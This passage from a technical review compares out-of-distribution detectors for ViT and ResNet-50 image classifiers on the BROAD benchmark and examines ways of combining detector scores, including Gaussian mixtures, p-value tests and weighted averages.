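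Last-layer Mahalanobis has the highest average of the 17 scores on ViT, 77.6, and the third-lowest on ResNet-50, 62.2. SHE is the best on ResNet-50, with 71.9, but only seventh on ViT. Some of the changes on individual datasets are much larger:

| Detector and images | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CADet in-similarity, iNaturalist | 8.30 | 88.08 |
| DICE, iNaturalist | 51.43 | 92.50 |
| Mahalanobis (first block), snow | 7.00 | 88.67 |
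| DICE, BigGAN | 86.29 | 51.23 |

On ViT, CADet's in-similarity rates unknown plants as more normal than the training classes, a failure that testing on ResNet-50 would not reveal.

The two classifiers have different architectures, but training also matters. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways. They used eight OOD datasets, ranging from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

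They then measured how much of the variation in AUC came from each source. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%. Another 21% came from the interaction between model and detector, meaning that particular detectors suited particular models. Much less came from some detectors being better overall, or from some models being easier to work with.

Detection AUC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly as newer training methods raised accuracy further. ReAct, ASH and several other detectors performed at or near their best on the standard model. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that these detectors are over-specialised to it, because newer training methods change the patterns of large features they rely on. Gram, which uses statistics from many layers, was more stable.

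This study shows that two classifiers are a small sample, so BROAD's rankings may apply mainly to the two models tested. The study covers only novel classes and artificial patterns, so it doesn't show how training affects the detection of attacks or multi-class images.

### Does a detector's purpose explain its failures?

Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that detectors reliably catch only what their designers prepared them for. The ViT results seem to support this, since 13 of the 17 scores have their highest AUC on novel classes, the usual target of this research. But on ResNet-50, all 17 have their highest AUC on corruptions. The detectors have the same designs on both models, so what they were designed to catch can't fully explain the results.

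ImageNet-O complicates this comparison because its deliberately difficult images lower the novel-class average for confidence scores on ResNet-50. Without ImageNet-O, energy would do about as well on novel classes (an AUC of about 90) as on corruptions (91).

Individual detectors don't fit the explanation well either. DICE came out of research on novel classes, but with ViT it is close to guessing on them, and it is the best of the 17 detectors on synthetic images. The Mahalanobis detector fits better. Lee and colleagues intended it for both novel classes and attacks, and its all-layer version does well on both with ViT, but it does even better on corruptions. The results clearly show that performance varies, but the researchers inferred the cause and ran no experiment that changed a detector's purpose while keeping its signal the same.

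A better explanation is that a detector works when a shift happens to change the signal it measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, makes a similar general argument. Confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, and feature scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source. A classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, because it never had to learn how dogs differ from both.

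BROAD and Krumpl and colleagues' study both contain evidence that MSP, which relies on the classifier's confidence, is partly a detector of likely mistakes. In BROAD, MSP separates ViT's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs from its correct answers with an AUC of 89, while all-layer Mahalanobis has only 55. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, MSP separated OOD images from ordinary images with an AUC of 91 when the classifier got the ordinary images right, but only 68 when it got them wrong.

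Li and colleagues conclude that using such classifiers for OOD detection is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong as a practical verdict, since last-layer Mahalanobis reaches 97 on novel classes with ViT. A signal that measures something other than whether an input is OOD can still be useful when the two usually agree, but nobody can tell in advance when they will differ.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a feature-based detector would improve if it ignored irrelevant features. They used four ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). For each combination, they found the main directions in which the features of the ordinary and unfamiliar images varied. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis detector the highest AUC. This raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average.

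However, choosing the directions required access to the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one dataset didn't transfer to others. With a small ViT, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The features also lacked some of the information needed for detection. Even a linear classifier trained to separate ordinary features from unfamiliar ones made errors on the harder datasets.

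All three of these datasets contain novel classes, so the useful features change even within one of BROAD's five kinds. BROAD's own results show the same problem. With ResNet-50, MSP has an AUC of 88 on iNaturalist and 29 on ImageNet-O, while last-layer Mahalanobis has 63 and 84.

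## Combining detectors with a Gaussian mixture

Detectors that fail on different images might catch more together than any one alone, but using several requires a rule for combining their scores into one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues treat an image's scores as the coordinates of a point. They learn where the points of ordinary images usually lie, and flag an image if its point lies somewhere unusual.

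Fitting the mixture to eight detector scores discards more information than fitting it to the image features directly, but leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. The covariance matrix of one Gaussian over eight scores has 36 separate entries. Over the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 produces per image, it would have about 2.1 million, far too many to estimate well from tens of thousands of images.

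### The method step by step

1. Compute the candidate scores for ImageNet photographs that the classifier wasn't trained on.
2. Drop any score that is close to random at spotting the classifier's mistakes on these photographs. The researchers dropped the length of the logit vector and first-block Mahalanobis.
3. If two scores are highly correlated, keep the one that spots mistakes better.
4. Take a held-out set of 45,000 photographs and fit a Gaussian mixture to the scores of those that the classifier labels correctly.
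5. Compute the same scores for each new image, and flag the image if the mixture's density at that point is below a threshold.

No step uses OOD images. Step 4 leaves out misclassified photographs because they often have unusual scores, which the mixture would otherwise count as normal. Given the two classifiers' accuracy, roughly 33,000 photographs remain for ResNet-50 and 38,000 for ViT.

The density at a point $s$ with $d$ scores is a weighted sum of $n$ bell-shaped distributions:

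$$p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d \, |\Sigma_i|}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (s-\mu_i)\right)$$

Component $i$ has centre $\mu_i$, a shape given by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, and weight $w_i$. The weights add up to 1. The expectation-maximisation algorithm finds these values by alternating between estimating how likely each component is to have produced each point and updating these values to fit those estimates.

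The researchers tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 components and chose ten, which was best at detecting the classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. The number makes little difference. In this comparison, the average AUC over the five kinds of shift was 83.66 on ViT with ten components and 82.91 with one, and 73.46 and 71.85 on ResNet-50. With one component, the method is a Mahalanobis distance computed on scores instead of features, and combining the scores this way already gives most of the benefit on ViT.

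They built three sets of scores:

| Set | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ens-V (for ViT) | GradNorm, ODIN, Mahalanobis (all layers), Mahalanobis (last layer), CADet, DICE, MSP, maximum logit |
| Ens-R (for ResNet-50) | GradNorm, ODIN, Mahalanobis (all layers), Mahalanobis (last layer), CADet, ReAct, ViM, $D_\alpha$ |
| Ens-F (fast) | MSP, maximum logit, Mahalanobis (all layers), Mahalanobis (last layer), energy |

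The selection rule leaves room for judgement, because the researchers give no cutoff for "close to random". On ViT, all-layer Mahalanobis has an AUC of only 55 at spotting ordinary mistakes, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have removed it, even though it is the best single detector of attacks and corruptions. The researchers chose the members of Ens-F for speed, and two of them, energy and the maximum logit, perform almost identically.

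### Ordinary scores in an unusual combination

Suppose two scores both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. One image scores 1.5 on both, while another scores 1.5 on one and -1.5 on the other. None of these scores is unusual on its own, since about 13% of ordinary images are at least this far from the mean.

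For a single Gaussian, the density depends on the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre. With scores $a$ and $b$ and correlation $r$, this is

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2rab + b^2}{1 - r^2}$$

For (1.5, 1.5), this gives 0.45 / 0.19, or about 2.4. For (1.5, -1.5), it gives 8.55 / 0.19, or 45. About 31% of ordinary images would be farther out than 2.4, and practically none farther out than 45. Adding the two scores would miss the second case, because 1.5 and -1.5 add up to 0, which is the average.

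On ResNet-50, white-box PGD seems to produce this kind of mismatch, in which the classifier is very confident but the features are strange. Ens-V has an AUC of 91.6 on these images, higher than any of the 17 single detectors, even though six of its eight scores have AUCs below 50 on their own.

Those six scores can still help because the Gaussian mixture's density falls in both directions, so it can flag scores that are too low as well as too high. An ordinary detector flags only scores that are too high. For example, CADet's in-similarity has an AUC of only 8 on iNaturalist with ViT, but scores that far in the wrong direction are still unusual. Ens-V, which includes CADet, reaches 99 on iNaturalist, but last-layer Mahalanobis reaches 99.6 on its own, so this doesn't show how much CADet contributed.

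The method has trouble detecting images whose scores are too typical. On BigGAN images with ResNet-50, GradNorm alone has an AUC of 76, but Ens-V and Ens-R, which both include GradNorm, have only 46 and 48. The scores of these images probably lie closer to the dense centre of the mixture than those of many real photographs.

### Results in distribution shift detection

The table compares the mixtures with the single detector that has the best average AUC on each classifier.

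| Classifier and detector | Novel classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Multi-class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Mahalanobis (last layer) | 97.38 | 74.75 | 68.98 | 83.29 | 63.41 | 77.56 |
| ViT, Ens-V | 94.97 | 82.67 | 78.45 | 92.76 | 73.27 | 84.42 |
| ViT, Ens-F | 95.08 | 79.05 | 75.02 | 91.57 | 72.55 | 82.65 |
| ResNet-50, SHE | 76.71 | 68.37 | 63.87 | 89.79 | 60.91 | 71.93 |
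| ResNet-50, Ens-R | 80.42 | 75.21 | 62.38 | 90.56 | 60.79 | 73.87 |
| ResNet-50, Ens-F | 79.16 | 69.32 | 59.89 | 91.59 | 61.41 | 72.27 |

On ViT, Ens-V gains 6.86 points on average, a large improvement that covers most kinds of shift. Its AUC is at least 73 on all five kinds, while each individual detector falls to about 65 or lower on at least one.

The case is much weaker on ResNet-50. The researchers report a gain of 4.04 points, which matches Ens-R's lead over ReAct, whose average is 69.83. But SHE averages 71.93, and Ens-R beats it by only 1.94 points. The larger figure may date from before they added SHE to the comparison. Judged by its worst result, Ens-R is also no more consistent than SHE, since both have their lowest AUC, about 61, on multi-class images.

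Ens-V only ties with SHE on ResNet-50. Its average includes an AUC of 53.78 on multi-class images, but the appendix lists 61.29, which would raise the average to about 73.4.

One of the three mixtures has the highest AUC in four of the ten combinations of classifier and shift: synthetic and multi-class images on ViT, and adversarial and corrupted images on ResNet-50. Two of these leads are less than a point. On novel classes, the best single detector beats all three mixtures on both classifiers. The mixtures are meant for people who don't know which shift to expect, and somebody who expects only novel classes would do better with last-layer Mahalanobis on ViT or ViM on ResNet-50.

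### Error detection and cost

Ens-F, the mixture that takes the least compute, does best in error detection, where the goal is to flag only the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Its AUC, averaged over ordinary photographs, attacks and corruptions, is 90.99 on ViT, compared with 86.07 for SHE, the best single detector. On ResNet-50, its AUC is 86.10, barely ahead of $D_\alpha$ at 85.58.

These averages obscure a weakness on ordinary photographs. MSP detects ResNet-50's mistakes on them with an AUC of 86, compared with 79 for Ens-F and 77 for Ens-R. On ViT, MSP scores 89 and Ens-F 86. A density model flags any unusual combination of scores, including many unrelated to whether the label is right, whereas MSP directly measures the classifier's confidence in the label.

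The researchers measured cost in forward passes, where one pass is the time the classifier needs to label an image. These totals include the labelling itself:

| Detector | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ens-V | 11.53 | 13.92 |
| Ens-R | 10.25 | 10.92 |
| Ens-F | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| SHE | 1.03 | 1.00 |

CADet accounts for much of the running time of the two larger sets because its altered copies take about five passes. ODIN and GradNorm are also slow. On ViT, Ens-F keeps about three-quarters of Ens-V's gain and takes 25% more time than classification alone, which looks like a good trade-off. On ResNet-50, Ens-R is hard to justify because it takes almost eleven times as long as SHE to gain 1.94 points.

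### Does a better model of ordinary images detect more?

An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* seems to count against density models in general. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to ResNet-50's features, with one component per ImageNet class. They then made the model worse by gradually moving its covariance matrices towards the identity matrix, which leaves out how the features vary together. The model got better at detecting OOD images as it got worse at describing ordinary ones.

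They illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional example. Ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and strange values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the ordinary values treats values far from 0 in either direction as strange. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, treats larger values as always stranger, which happens to be the ideal rule here. Its AUC is about 92, compared with about 86 for the accurate model.

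But the wrong model has the higher AUC only because the strange values lie on the right. If they were centred on -2 instead, its AUC would fall to about 8, while the accurate model would still have 86. BROAD contains this kind of reversal. On ResNet-50, ODIN's scores shift in the expected direction for iNaturalist and in the opposite direction for white-box PGD. A density model gives up some accuracy on a known kind of shift in exchange for protection against unknown ones.

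Li and colleagues also modelled thousands of features, not a handful of detector scores, so their experiment doesn't show that a better-fitting mixture of scores would be worse at detection. One result on BROAD hints that it might be. Twenty components can fit the ordinary images more closely than ten, but they lower the average AUC by about 2 points on both classifiers. The drop could also come from overfitting to quirks of the photographs used to fit the mixture.

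Another of their points, that density depends on the units of measurement, does carry over to detector scores. Replacing the top probability with its logarithm leaves MSP's own AUC unchanged, because the images stay in the same order. But it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so it can change which images have a low density. An engineer therefore can't use the AUCs of single detectors to decide which version of a score to put into the mixture.

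Li and colleagues also tested a simpler combination, the sum of the standardised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. This helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. They argue that combining scores can't help when both the features and the logits lack the necessary information. The same limit applies to the Gaussian mixture, since all its scores come from one classifier. However, Li and colleagues' three datasets test only unfamiliar content, where BROAD's mixtures don't beat the best single detector either. Most of the mixtures' advantage on ViT comes from the other four kinds of shift.

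### Attacks aimed at the detector

The attacks in BROAD try to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the mixture could search for an image that the classifier mislabels but whose scores stay in a dense region of the mixture. Guille-Escuret and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who defeated a range of detectors by adapting the attack's loss to evade them, but they report no such attack on their own mixture.

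Combining scores might make attacks harder, because all the scores have to look plausible together, but the evidence from *TriScore*, which combines three, is discouraging. Attacks designed against it succeeded, and many of the resulting images also got past energy, MSP and GradNorm, which they weren't designed to fool. *TriScore* suggests adding randomness to the combination rule, or steps that an attacker can't follow with gradients, but leaves this to future work.

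### Other ways to combine scores

The simplest alternative is to add the detectors' scores. *CORE* (2026) splits an image's features into two perpendicular parts, computes a score from each, standardises both scores and adds them, on the idea that scores from separate parts should fail on different images. The two scores still had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 on held-out data, so they aren't fully independent.

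Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warned against adding scores together. If a shift raises one score by 1 and lowers another, independent score by 1, their sum behaves exactly as it does on ordinary images. They instead turn each score into a *p-value*, roughly the share of ordinary images that score at least as high, and flag an image if one p-value is very small or several are fairly small. With two scores, a 10% limit on false alarms and a safety margin they call conservative, the method flags an image if either p-value is below about 1.7% or both are below about 3.3%.

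Given enough ordinary images for calibration, this rule keeps false alarms below the chosen limit with high probability, no matter how the scores depend on each other. Guille-Escuret and colleagues offer no such guarantee, though an engineer could compute the same kind of p-value from the mixture's density. But the rule checks each score separately, so it would miss the image at (1.5, -1.5), whose p-values would be about 7% and 93%, both too large to raise an alarm.

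Magesh and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, as in-distribution data, and other image collections as OOD data. On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, they combined 11 scores and caught 97% to 98% of the images in each of four OOD collections, at a false alarm rate of 10%. The energy score alone caught 73% to 81%. They didn't test attacks, corruptions, generated images or images with several classes.

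*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines scores by multiplying them. One factor depends on whether the logits and the nearest class average in feature space assign the image to the same class. On a ViT, the two agreed on 90% of ImageNet photographs but on only 43% to 66% of the images in four OOD datasets. Like the Gaussian mixture, this factor uses the relationship between two signals.

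Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that the product separates ordinary and OOD images at least as well as the best single score. The proof measures separation by the difference between the two groups' average scores. Doubling a score doubles this difference without changing its AUC, so the proof doesn't guarantee a higher AUC. In tests on unfamiliar objects, scenes and textures, the method had an average AUC of 94.10 on one convolutional network, compared with 92.94 for the best rival. On a ViT, its lead was only 0.12 points. None of the tests covered BROAD's other four kinds of shift.

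*TriScore* combines energy with two other signals: how easily a small change in the features could alter the label, and how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. It averages the three scores, giving more weight to any that are unusually high. If the standardised scores are 0, 0 and 3, and anything above 0.5 counts as unusual, the 3 gets about 97% of the weight. The result is 2.9, compared with 1 for a plain average. Unusually low scores get no extra weight, so unlike the Gaussian mixture, this rule cannot treat excessive confidence as suspicious.

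"Expecting the Unexpected" tested the combined detector on novel classes, textures and ten attacks, using four classifiers. It had the highest average AUC under attack on all four, between 62 and 72, but seven of the 15 other methods did better on the unattacked OOD images. On ResNet-50 under attack, the measure of how easily the label could change did better by itself than the full combination did.

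If examples of OOD images are available, a model can learn the combination rule from them. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 19 scores from classifiers of plants and animals. Their tests included photographs of unfamiliar species and of things that aren't organisms. With a threshold that rejected 1% of in-distribution images, a detector for the iNaturalist classifier caught 83.3% of the non-organism photographs, up from 54.3%. The most useful scores differed between datasets, and a random forest can adapt to that only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar images it will later need to detect.
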